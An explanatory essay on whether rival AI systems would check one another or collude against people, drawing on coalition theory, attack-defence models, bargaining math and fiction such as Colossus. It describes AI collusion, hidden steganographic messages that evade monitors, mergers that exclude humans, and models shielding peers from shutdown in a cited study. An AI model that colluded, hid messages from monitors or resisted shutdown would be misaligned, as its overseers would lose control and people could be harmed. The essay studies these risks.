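Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues studied how a mixed group of AI systems might behave by having language models debate ten questions on subjects such as assisted dying, free speech and universal basic income. One question was how to stop the exploitation of the Earth and its animals "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The models had no set role in part of the experiment, while in another part each was given one, such as an advocate for conservation, an advocate for people, or a problem solver focused only on efficiency.

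The models formed two groups, one that the paper calls proprietary and one of open models. The results for the proprietary group cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok-2, LLaMA and Mistral, but the description of the method names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and omits Gemini and Mistral. The open group included Qwen, Dolphin-Phi and OpenChat, and the paper's lists for this group do not match either.

Each group also had provocateurs. A human expert challenged the proprietary models' ethical limits, for instance by questioning the intrinsic value of human life. In the other group, the provocateurs were two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca, which argued aggressively against human-centred values, and TinyLlama, which proposed extreme solutions such as government by AI to protect nature.

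ChatGPT rated how risky each comment was, and other labels recorded whether a comment favoured protecting or harming people and ecosystems. An "Opinion Stability Index" tracked changes of position using a comment's meaning (weighted 40 percent), complexity and emotional tone (30 percent each). When the index fell below a threshold, further measures checked whether a provocateur had recently made a similar point.

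The proprietary models mostly favoured protecting people and rarely shifted in response to the human provocateur, though LLaMA was the most easily influenced of this group. The proprietary models' comments fell into at most five clusters of meaning, compared with more than twelve for the open models. The open models changed position more often, and OpenChat was the most easily influenced of these. Qwen and Dolphin-Phi often agreed with the provocateurs. Both groups remained friendly in tone.

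Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take the greater variety among the open models as evidence that "managed misalignment" makes a population of AI systems more resilient. But they measured variety without testing whether it prevents harm. The comparison is also uneven, because one group faced a single human and the other faced two AI provocateurs. A model that repeated its view in an angrier tone would also score as less stable, even if its position stayed the same.

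The debates also do not show what goals the models would pursue, because a model told to argue for conservation will do so, and will argue the opposite side if the instruction changes. A provocateur who changes a model's position in a debate has therefore not necessarily changed its attitude. The experiment did not vary the number of agents, so it could not test whether the risk falls exponentially. Proprietary models from rival companies largely agreed with one another, which if anything counts against independence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think this agreement may come from shared biases in the models' training data.

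## Whether rival AI systems protect people by checking one another

Having several AI systems can make it likelier that at least one of them is not hostile. Whether that helps people depends on what this system can do about the others, and why it would bother. Several writers expect rival AI systems to restrain one another, much as European states used to combine against whichever of them grew too strong. The argument needs four things to be true:

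1. Several AI systems have similar enough power that none can defeat all the others together.
2. Some of them side with people, because they care about people or because they need allies.
3. They can detect a hostile system and stop it in time.
4. People survive the fight.

### Who makes the argument

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a singleton is once power-seeking general AI exists, which they call the polarity problem. They begin by supposing that each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and the philosophers tentatively judge that people would be safer. They add that even if most of the systems don't share human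 values, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, claims more modestly in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that a world with many AI powers may be a lesser evil than one where a single organisation has sole control, and that it deserves more study. She grants that dangerous weapons could spread widely in a multipolar world and that one of the systems might attempt a takeover at any time. But she argues that an organisation with sole control could lock in its own values and attract ruthless people to its top jobs. It would also test its systems less thoroughly than a field of rivals would, so an AI could deceive it more easily. And if a bid for sole control looked likely to succeed, rival powers might attack first.

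In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares misaligned AI systems to criminals and sociopaths, who make up a noticeable share of the population without destroying society. He thinks other systems could contain a single rogue AI if enough of them were aligned and attack was not much easier than defence.

The novelist David Brin wants people to deliberately create a balance of power among AI systems. In his WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes a limited number of separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength, which earn rewards for reporting one another's misconduct. He rejects three familiar pictures of AI: tools of a few large institutions, a swarm that copies itself everywhere, and a single all-powerful machine. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, respectively. The idea of AI systems checking one another is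 older than Brin's essay, and one Foresight Institute text names Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* as its most influential early statement.

Yann LeCun expects AI systems to have no drive to dominate unless someone builds one in. While LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, the journalist Billy Perrigo asked him what would happen if someone did. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI". He said smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones, and compared this to societies having police and armies. In an interview with TIME, he called the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence "preposterous".

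These writers have different distributions of power in mind. LeCun's good systems are smarter than the bad ones, but he doesn't explain what would keep them ahead. Police usually have far more force than the criminals they face. Armies are often evenly matched, and when they are, they fight wars. Brin wants power to be equal, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a friendly minority might be enough. Whether a friendly minority would be enough depends on what everyone else does.

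### A three-way contest

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of coalitions in groups of three. He assumed that each member wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger member can control a weaker one, and that allies add their strengths together. If a hostile AI has a strength of 4, an indifferent one 3 and a cooperative one 2, any two of them together are stronger than the third.

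For these strengths, Caplow's theory predicts that the weakest member is always in the winning pair. The member with a strength of 3 prefers the weakest as an ally because it would then control both its ally and the loser. If it joined the strongest, it would be the junior partner and control only the loser. The strongest would control both of the others whichever one it joined, so it has no preference.

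The hostile and cooperative systems want opposite things for people, which rules out one of the two remaining pairs. That leaves an alliance between the indifferent and cooperative systems, which is good for people. But an indifferent AI may care less about control and more about resources than Caplow's members do. Both of the other systems need its help, so it will decide the outcome based on what they offer.

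Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide and people need 20 of them. The cooperative system can offer the indifferent system at most 80, because it wants to keep people alive. A system that is hostile enough could offer all 100, since it would give up anything else to have people gone. But after the victory, the hostile system, with a strength of 4, could refuse to hand anything over to the indifferent system, which has a strength of 3. The cooperative system has a strength of only 2, so it could not refuse. If the indifferent system thinks the hostile one is less than 80 percent likely to keep its word, it does better with the cooperative system's best offer.

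People would still not be safe after that alliance won. With the hostile system gone, the indifferent system would outweigh the cooperative one by 3 to 2 and might want the last 20 units too. The cooperative system may therefore have a reason to weaken the hostile system without destroying it, so that the indifferent system cannot attack the cooperative one without exposing itself to the hostile one.

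The contest changes completely with different strengths:

| Hostile | Indifferent | Cooperative | Who can win alone | What people's fate depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Nobody | Which ally the indifferent system chooses |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Nobody, but the hostile system equals the other two together | Small advantages, perhaps including human help |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | The hostile system | Nothing they can count on |
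| 2 | 6 | 3 | The indifferent system | Whether they are useful or in the way |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | The cooperative system | The protector's idea of what is good for them |

In a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other single party from being more powerful than all the others combined. Coalitions against a hostile system matter only when its power is between those two levels, which Millidge thinks are far apart.

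In his talk, he also identifies a problem with the offers. People can trade easily because they want many different things at different times. Two AI systems that each care about only one thing have much less to exchange. If the indifferent system wants nothing except the land where people live, a cooperative system has nothing to offer it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for safety includes coalitions, but their mathematical models assume that AI systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, because a stronger system would still gain by attacking after the weaker one had made concessions. If no promise between AI systems is credible, an indifferent system has little reason to trust any ally, hostile or cooperative. If promises are credible, all the systems might settle instead of fighting, with no guarantee that the settlement would include people. The balance-of-power argument works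 best where the indifferent and cooperative systems can trust each other and neither can trust the hostile one. The strengths of 4, 3 and 2 produce this situation, but other strengths may not.

### Catching a hostile system

An alliance against a hostile AI cannot form until the other systems know which one is hostile. Brin would require every AI above a certain level of ability to keep a "soul kernel", an identifying core stored in a specific piece of hardware. People and other AI systems could check for this core before doing business with a system, and turn away any system without one. A system that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn memory, processing power or other resources. Brin argues that soon only AI systems will be fast enough to catch other AI systems lying, so a scheme built on rivalry might keep working after human regulators can no longer keep up. Brin (2026) repeats the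 historical argument for this scheme, that only competition among lawyers, businesses and scientists has ever restrained human predators.

The rewards could upset the balance that the scheme depends on. If each successful denunciation makes a system 10 percent stronger, ten of them make it about 2.6 times as strong. If it began as one of three equal systems, it would then be stronger than the other two combined. A limit on rewards would prevent this, but systems that reached the limit would have nothing more to gain by informing on others.

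An AI system would gain as much from a false accusation as from a true one unless somebody could tell them apart. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, human experts can't be certain whether to believe Elara-3 or Agent-4. A judge can usually follow what two opposing lawyers are arguing about, but Brin doesn't describe the courts that would hear cases between AI systems. He ends his essay by admitting he doesn't know whether his proposal will work.

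Experiments with current models give some reason for doubt. The models in the peer-preservation study sometimes shielded other AI systems from shutdown. The study offered no reward for reporting peers, so it doesn't test Brin's scheme directly, but it shows that informers may need a strong incentive. Models that make the same mistakes could also overlook the same warning signs.

AI systems may have better ways to inspect one another than people do. Millidge suggests that they could read each other's internal states, which might make deception very hard. Duettmann mentions research on programs that read each other's code and cooperate only after verifying how the other will respond. Both methods need access that a hostile system would not willingly give. Still, if inspection were routine, refusing it would be a reason for suspicion, as it is with a system that has no soul kernel.

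### Attack, defence and a head start

Once the other systems have identified a threat, they need time to respond. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems that start at different times. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

A < L + D

where A is the time that the attack takes, D the time that the defence takes, and L how far the rival lags behind the leader. Suppose that an attack takes 20 days, a defence takes 10 and the rival started 5 days late. Its defence is ready on day 15, so both systems survive. If it had started 12 days late, it would have been ready on day 22, two days after the leader had disabled it.

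The formula favours attackers. A defender that works exactly as fast as its attacker still loses because it starts later. The lag, the attack and the defence can be ranked from longest to shortest in six ways, and the attacker is certain to win in the four where the attack is not the longest. The defender has a chance in the other two.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then assign illustrative probabilities. If the lag is probably months long and attacks and defences take days, the chance that the leader can disable its rival is at least 92 percent. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack of 30 days and a defence of 3 days, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows the real values, so these results show only how much the chance depends on the lag and the speed of attack.

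Cybersecurity gives some idea of which side would be faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If software has 100 equally hard-to-find flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1 percent chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker found. If the defender repairs 90 and the attacker finds 10, the attacker still has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one that works. If the defender repairs all 100, the attack cannot succeed. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may have it when they invest enough to find nearly everything.

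Better design can also make a flaw less useful to an attacker. Duettmann gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core that gives each component access only to what it needs, so an attacker that breaks into one component does not automatically control the rest. Mathematical proofs show that the components stay isolated, and autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Millidge thinks that cyber conflict generally favours defence, especially with AI security engineers, but he suspects that an AI that had improved itself over many rounds would be very good at attack.

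Biological weapons are harder to assess. Millidge imagines a leading AI that tries to use them to kill or incapacitate its competitors' staff, an attack he thinks might take weeks or months to prepare. The attacker would have to work in secret, while the defenders could work openly with AI systems almost as capable as the attacker.

That assumes that the defenders can protect human bodies as quickly as computers. An AI can send a security update to a million machines in minutes, but after it designs a vaccine, somebody still has to manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. An AI could therefore defend itself and still fail to defend anyone else. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula covers only attacks on AI systems. For attacks on people, they recommend models of conventional war. A world with several surviving AI systems and no surviving people would count as multipolar in their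 terms.

### Deterrence

Attacking can be a bad choice even when it would probably succeed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their model to AI systems that weigh the chance of victory against the consequences of failure, such as lost trade or retaliation. Suppose a leader values victory at 100 units, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. A milder penalty for failure lowers that threshold. If a failed attack still leaves the leader with 50 units, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20 percent.

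Extra rivals help too, because the leader has to defeat them all to rule alone. If it has an 80 percent chance against each, and the chances are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of defeating two and a 51 percent chance of defeating three. In the example where failure leaves it with nothing, it would attack two rivals but not three. A leader that isn't sure it is ahead has a further reason to concentrate on defence, because another system may already be preparing an attack.

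Both calculations are less reassuring if the leader is hostile. A hostile leader values peace less, because people go on living, so it will accept worse odds. If it values peace at only 40 units, it takes five rivals to deter it rather than three. The rivals also have to differ from one another. If they all run similar software, a single method of attack might work against every one of them, and the leader's chance of beating five would stay close to 80 percent. A hostile system that wanted people dead more than it wanted to rule might not need to defeat any rivals.

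### Leads that outgrow alliances

Even a slightly stronger AI could pull away from the rest if it can use its power to gain more. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a larger empire produces more science and more soldiers and so grows even faster. When several people play, the leader rarely pulls away, because the others ally against it. Over time the players tend to settle into two large alliances of nearly equal strength. Millidge expects AI systems to behave similarly if several emerge at about the same time.

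The other systems need time to form an alliance against a hostile one. Suppose the hostile system has a strength of 4 and grows by 10 percent a month, while the other two have strengths of 3 and 2 and grow by 5 percent. After about five months the hostile system is stronger than the other two combined, so an alliance that forms in the sixth month is too late.

A lead can also be decisive when all the systems grow at the same rate. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If each system's power doubles every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as strong as each rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as strong, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. The leader is stronger than two equal rivals combined once its lead is longer than one doubling, and stronger than eight once its lead is longer than three. Millidge similarly writes that for a singleton to emerge, a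 self-improving AI's doubling time must be much shorter than its lead.

He is slightly inclined to doubt that growth would be that fast. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a leader with a short head start would complete few rounds of improvement before its rivals caught up. Additional computing power also seems to bring diminishing returns, and chips and power stations take months or years to build. But he allows that an AI might learn new skills without training a successor. A large AI organisation might also avoid the internal conflicts and slow communication that hold back large human ones, which would let it benefit from its size for longer.

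### The cost of being careful

In the argument so far, a protective AI has the same freedom of action as its opponent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", in which the constraints that make a system safe also make it slightly less capable. In their formula, this could lengthen its defence time. In the earlier example, the attack takes 20 days, the defence takes 10 and the lag is 5. If getting human approval and checking for harm to bystanders doubles the defence time, the defender will be ready on day 25 instead of day 15, after the attacker has won on day 20.

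Millidge calls it a paradox that many measures which stop a misaligned AI from harming people also stop an aligned AI from eliminating its misaligned rivals. These measures make a singleton, whether good or bad, less likely.

The American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) dramatizes the problem. Harold Finch, a programmer, builds the Machine, which watches people through cameras and telephones to predict violence. Finch fears what it could become, so he makes it erase its memory every night and limits its output to little more than a number that identifies a person, with no indication of whether that person is a victim or a killer.

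A rival called Samaritan has no comparable limits. Before Samaritan's backers can bring it fully online, the Machine sends Finch's team to a congressman whose support the backers need. Killing him might stop Samaritan, but Finch refuses. Samaritan soon begins operating, hunts the Machine and nearly destroys it. Samaritan kills people who threaten its plans, but it presents itself as humanity's guide, so it isn't hostile in the strict sense.

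In the last season, Finch releases a computer virus that attacks both systems and spreads to other computers. A copy of Samaritan escapes to a satellite, where a copy of the Machine destroys it. The protective system wins only after its maker accepts risks he had spent years trying to avoid. Neither side has a third AI to recruit. With such an ally to make up for its limits, the Machine could have kept more of them.

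Restraint can have advantages that the series mostly leaves out. People are more likely to give computers, information and legal authority to an AI they have reason to trust, while a hostile one has to hide its preparations. People can also give defenders a head start. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automated systems that find and repair software flaws. If such a system saved the careful defender 10 days, the defender would again be ready on day 15. The Machine gets little of this help, because its existence is secret and the government it serves switches to Samaritan.

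### People in the crossfire

Other AI systems might stop a hostile one and still fail to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AI systems, even if many of them are on humanity's side.

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Faster-than-light travel and advanced automation fail in the inner regions, while superintelligent beings called Powers live at the outer edge. Human researchers accidentally wake an ancient, malevolent Power called the Blight, which takes over whole civilisations and uses their inhabitants as tools. Most other Powers take little interest in lesser beings, and the Blight kills one that does get involved.

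A ship escapes from the researchers' base carrying the Countermeasure, which can stop the Blight. When a man named Pham Nuwen activates it, the region where advanced technology fails expands across a vast part of the galaxy and traps the Blight. The expansion also strands starships far from any port and ruins civilisations that depended on machines that no longer work. Before then, a fleet from other species that blame humans for the Blight attacks the human worlds of Sjandra Kei and kills billions.

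Humanity survives, so the check on the hostile power works by the most minimal standard. The Countermeasure is designed to stop the Blight, but nobody asks the inhabitants of the affected region whether they accept the deaths it causes. A cooperative AI would count those deaths as a loss, but it might still choose the same weapon if the Blight would otherwise take everyone.

Far fewer bystanders die in *Person of Interest*, partly because Samaritan wants a working society to govern and prefers to stay hidden. The Blight needs neither secrecy nor anyone's consent. How dangerous a war between AI systems is to people therefore depends on what those systems want from human society, as well as on their weapons.

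Repeated wars could cancel the advantage that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see in having many systems. Suppose that a multipolar world begins safely but has a 5 percent chance in each decade of a war that kills everyone. After about 450 years, the chance that anyone is still alive falls below 10 percent, worse than the single gamble on one superintelligence in the thought experiment. If the risk is 0.5 percent per decade, the chance takes about 4,600 years to fall that low. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the single gamble could be safer if conflict is likely to persist, though on balance they still prefer several systems. The comparison also assumes that the risk stays constant, which it won't if competition changes the systems or their attitudes.

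## Agreements among AI systems that leave people out

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two computers built to fight each other make peace, and people lose control of both. The United States of North America gives the computer Colossus irreversible command of its nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine without emotions will keep the peace better than politicians. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian. Each machine asks for a link to the other, and both governments agree. The machines start by exchanging mathematics and soon move on to scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for anyone to monitor.

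When the governments cut the link between Colossus and Guardian, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in, but the explosions kill thousands. Colossus later takes control of the world. The computers order the death of Guardian's designer, whom they consider redundant, and Colossus evicts the residents of the Isle of Wight to make room for a more advanced computer. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, Colossus announces that it has fused with Guardian.

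Jones makes the agreement easy to reach. Each computer exists to defend a country, so their goals conflict mainly over which one to protect, and that conflict disappears once they rule both. Colossus also plans to improve humanity and predicts that people will come to love it. People survive, but they have no say in how they live. Several writers on AI argue that systems with much less in common would reach similar agreements, and that systems indifferent to people would have no reason to include people in them.

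### Why rivals would settle

War destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two equally strong AI systems each want all the available resources, and a war would destroy 20 percent of them. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, so on average a war is worth 40 percent of the original total to each. Any peaceful split that gives both more than 40 percent is better for both. If one system has an 80 percent chance of winning, a war is worth 64 percent to it and 16 percent to its rival, which still leaves 20 percent to bargain over. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal. The Manila Protocols in *Reign of Steel* are a peaceful split between systems that agree on very little.

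When parties bargain, each can insist on roughly what it would win by fighting. If people have no chance against either of two AI systems and neither system needs them, the two can divide everything between themselves and leave people with nothing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the twenty would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people.

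In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also conclude that deals between people and AI systems depend on a balance of power. They call such a deal a hopeful possibility, but deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and an AI focused on its own survival would probably keep a deal only until it could take over. They think AI systems are more like invasive species than predators, because predators need some of their prey to survive, while developers design AI systems to do what people do now. A native species that loses to an invasive one ends up with a smaller role or none.

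Deals between AI systems have a similar weakness. Suppose the two equal systems have split everything evenly, but both can see that next year one of them will have a 90 percent chance of winning a war. A war will then be worth 72 percent to that system, so it will no longer accept half, and its rival will be able to keep at most 28 percent. The rival does better by attacking now, while a war is still worth 40 percent to it. Both would prefer a binding promise to keep the even split. Without one, they fight, and each can expect less than the half it already had.

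Agreements among AI systems that leave people out face a commitment problem. Hammond and colleagues list commitment and trust among seven factors that can make interactions between AI systems go wrong, and note that a lack of credible commitments can prevent deals that would benefit everyone involved. The argument that AI systems would make agreements that exclude people therefore depends on their being better than people at committing to keep agreements.

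### How AI systems might bind themselves

Yudkowsky gives an example in which people use one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. The checker secretly wants paperclips, and the designer secretly wants staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it can trust the offer and approve a dangerous design. People cannot join such deals because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

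In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. A superhuman checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, but a human inspector sees nothing unusual.

Ruthenis, in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, describes a similar arrangement as a merger. Once AI systems can specify their own goals precisely, they can build a successor that scores outcomes by a weighted sum of those goals:

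U = a × U₁ + (1 − a) × U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the scores of the two original systems, and the weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the first one's bargaining power. Both systems hand over all their resources to the successor. This could solve the commitment problem in the earlier example, because after the merger neither system has a separate army that could outgrow the other's. The system that expects to become stronger also has a reason to merge early, since its rival would otherwise attack. Consensus-1 in AI 2027 is a successor of this kind.

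To take part in the merger, people would need to know how to specify their own goals and recognise them in a program's code. Ruthenis points out that if they knew that, they could build an aligned AI directly and would not need to play misaligned ones off against each other. An AI could teach them the method, but an indifferent one would gain nothing by adding another party to share with. It could also teach them a false method, and they could not tell.

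Ruthenis also describes how AI systems could conspire without any contact. Any situation has a best action for an agent with given goals, so the better two systems reason, the more alike their reasoning should become. Each superintelligence could then predict the others by examining its own thinking, and would conclude that if it joined a conspiracy against people, the others would join too. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogation rooms.

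This argument is less convincing than the one about mergers. Good reasoners should come to agree about facts, but they may still use different rules for deciding when to trust someone. Ruthenis argues that if every system planned to betray the rest, they would all predict this and be unable to cooperate, so each would do better to adopt a rule of keeping its word, knowing that the others would do the same. That could work for exact copies, but two systems from different developers would first have to find out whether they are similar enough, which may be as hard as checking a promise.

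Ruthenis considers these methods plausible but unnecessary. Ruthenis argues that oligarchs who hate one another still exploit the rest of the population because powerful parties can negotiate with each other more often and in more detail than weak ones can. In one example, two hostile industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, and the nation considers it, but the two nations' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. Hints of the scheme come out in their talks, the second nation makes a better offer, and the tribe loses. Colossus and Guardian have the same advantage over their makers once nobody can follow their conversation.

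A reader replied in the comments that real colonial powers did the opposite, mostly racing and fighting one another, and that some native peoples chose a side. They added that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock and the Pequot, probably in part because of which colonists each people allied with. Ruthenis asked in return how often colonised peoples ended up better off. The historical record therefore gives little support to the idea that strong powers reliably join forces, but it also shows that weaker peoples can lose badly even when those powers are divided.

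The same reader objected to the assumption that every AI is misaligned. Systems that care about people to some extent could ally around that shared goal, and the misaligned systems might then form a rival alliance out of necessity. In that case, an agreement among some AI systems could protect people from the others, depending on the two alliances' relative strength, as in the earlier three-way contest.

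### Why collusion can fail

AI systems collude when they coordinate at the expense of the people they are supposed to serve. Collusion is difficult under some conditions. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that people can readily prevent it. His argument covers AI systems that answer questions, including questions about what to do. He lists conditions that would make collusion easier or harder, without assuming that any one system is trustworthy.

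| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plot works without everyone | One defector can ruin the plot |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One at a time, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

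Drexler argues that the conditions in the last column are practical and often good engineering anyway. Several different systems would propose competing plans, and others would look for flaws in them. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and further systems would monitor the work and report to people. The systems that answer questions would not remember earlier questions, so they could not build relationships with one another. Drexler compares the arrangement to a human organisation, which can do more than any of its members without being a single mind.

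An invented example shows how much the number of systems matters. Suppose a successful plot would give the AI systems 100 units of resources to share equally, and it works only if all of them join. A system that reports the plot gets 3 units. If anyone reports it, those who joined are shut down and get nothing. With two systems, each 95 percent sure that the other will join, joining is worth 47.5 units on average, so both join. With twenty systems that decide independently, and the same 95 percent confidence in each of the others, the chance that the other nineteen all join is about 38 percent, and each share falls to 5 units. Joining is then worth about 1.9 units on average, less than the 3 units for reporting.

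Two changes reverse this result. If the twenty systems are so alike that they always make the same choice, each can count on the others, joining is worth the full 5 units, and the plot goes ahead. The plot can also go ahead if the prize is much bigger than any reward people can offer. If success were worth a million units, reporting for 3 units would be the better choice only with about 150 or more independent systems. Ruthenis makes a similar point about an AI that might help people for two extra paperclips while also negotiating over how to divide the galaxy.

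Current models don't clearly meet Drexler's condition of diversity. They often make the same mistakes, and some protect other AI systems from shutdown without being asked. Having many AI systems may not help much either if a plot can succeed without all of them. The attack on Hugging Face went ahead although hundreds of OpenAI's agents did not take part.

Another reader of Ruthenis's essay thinks ordinary software design would prevent the problem. A system could answer a short request and then lose all memory of it, assessing a hospital patient's treatment one moment and a building's stability the next. It would not know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and it would run too fast to have computing power left for secret negotiations.

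This is close to what Drexler recommends, but developers have reasons to build something else. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents that act on their own and adapt during use to have a competitive advantage over systems that don't adapt or that keep people in the loop. An agent that remembers its past dealings can be more useful to its owner and can recognise a partner it has worked with before.

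Limiting communication is also difficult because AI systems could hide messages in ordinary-looking output, a technique called steganography. Ruthenis suggests that slightly odd phrasing or programming habits could carry a message that only another superintelligence would notice. People could assign an AI to find and report such messages, but it would have to read them, and the first one it read might contain a persuasive argument for changing sides.

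Drexler's argument is strongest when one careful organisation designs all the systems. It is weaker for systems like Colossus and Guardian, which rival states build separately and put in charge of weapons. Drexler accepts that incompetent, irresponsible or malicious people could build dangerous AI whatever others do, and says lasting safety therefore also requires stable defences.

Measures that help AI systems keep promises could also make collusion easier. To help with commitment problems, Hammond and colleagues suggest research on letting AI systems simulate or inspect one another. This might allow two military systems to confirm that neither is preparing a surprise attack, or that both will support a coup. Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting AI systems' power to make commitments, since they can bind themselves by mistake or use commitments for extortion. But if the two systems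 in the earlier example cannot bind themselves, they go to war, which may harm people.

### Paying for people's survival

A bargain among AI systems need not leave people out if one of the systems cares about them. Suppose that keeping people alive takes 0.1% of all resources. A cooperative AI holds 10% and would give up as much as half of that for their survival. An indifferent AI holds the rest, including the land where people live. It would give up 0.1% by sparing people, so it will accept any larger amount in exchange. If the two systems agree on a transfer between 0.1% and 5% of all resources, both gain and people survive. Safer-4 makes a similar trade with DeepCent-2 in AI 2027.

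Now suppose that the other system is hostile and that removing people is worth 0.06 to it. If it holds the land, it will want at least 0.061 to leave them there: 0.06 for not removing them and 0.001 for the resources they use. The cooperative AI will offer at most 0.05, so there is no deal and people die.

People do no better if the cooperative AI holds the land. Their survival is worth 0.05 to it and costs it 0.001, so it will give them up for anything above 0.049. The hostile AI will pay up to 0.06, so both systems gain if the cooperative AI gives people up at a price of, for example, 0.055. Who holds the land affects who gets paid but not whether people live, a result economists call the Coase theorem.

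More generally, if bargaining is easy and every system can afford what it offers, people survive when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

where each b is the most that one system would pay for people's survival and c is what their survival costs. For a hostile system b is negative, because it would pay for their removal. The table applies the formula with c = 0.001.

| Systems | Total they would pay | Do people survive? |
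|---|---|---|
| Cooperative and indifferent | 0.05 + 0 = 0.05 | Yes |
| Cooperative and hostile | 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01 | No |
| Cooperative and less hostile | 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 | Yes |
| Two indifferent | 0 + 0 = 0 | No |

In the last row, neither system wants people dead, but keeping them alive would take a thousandth of the systems' resources. Neither system is willing to give that up, so they remove people. This would happen even if the two systems were generous partners to each other. To avoid it, people would need to be useful to the systems in some way, such as by doing work for them.

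The outcome depends on how much power each AI has, as well as on its attitude toward people. If the cooperative AI is always willing to spend half of its resources, and the hostile AI values removing people at 0.06, the cooperative AI can outbid the hostile one when it holds slightly more than 12.2 percent of all resources instead of 10. A small shift in power before the negotiation could therefore decide whether people live.

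A cooperative AI that refused to give people up for any amount of resources would change the second row. If it held the land and could defend it, no offer from the hostile AI would succeed. If it did not hold the land, it could offer everything it had, a tenth of all resources, which is more than the 0.061 the hostile AI demands. Asimov's Calvinian robots come close to this, since the First Law forbids them to trade a human life for anything else.

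Several cooperative systems may fail to save people even when together they are willing to contribute enough. Suppose three systems would each contribute up to 0.0004, for a total of 0.0012, and 0.001 is needed to keep people alive. Each would prefer that the other two contribute, but two can raise only 0.0008, so if one contributes nothing, people die even though all three wanted to save them.

Private information can also prevent a deal. The cooperative AI has a reason to pretend that it would give up only 0.005, and the indifferent one has a reason to pretend that it would lose 0.02 by sparing people. If both keep up the pretense, they will not reach a deal, even though honesty would have revealed a wide range of terms acceptable to both. An indifferent AI might also try to get better terms by threatening people it has no other reason to harm.

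If a cooperative AI gives an indifferent AI resources in exchange for sparing people, the agreement also has to last. If the cooperative AI hands over all the resources at once, the indifferent AI can keep them and clear the land people live on the next day. Handing them over a little each year for as long as people are alive would be safer, but this works only while the cooperative AI still has resources that the indifferent one cannot take. Alternatively, the two AIs could merge into a successor that permanently gives people's survival some weight among its goals, and the cooperative AI would no longer have to defend the agreement.

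### Whether slight concern is enough

The cooperative AI in the example is willing to devote half of everything it owns to people, but the formula requires far less. With an indifferent partner, slightly more than 0.001 would be enough. Some researchers therefore hope that AI systems will spare people even if they care only a little about them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds it plausible that AI systems will be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are somewhat nice to animals, according to the LessWrong page *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* He thinks humanity as a whole would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to protecting whatever weaker agents existed. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, also thinks slight concern might be enough for AI systems to spare people, because doing so would take few resources.

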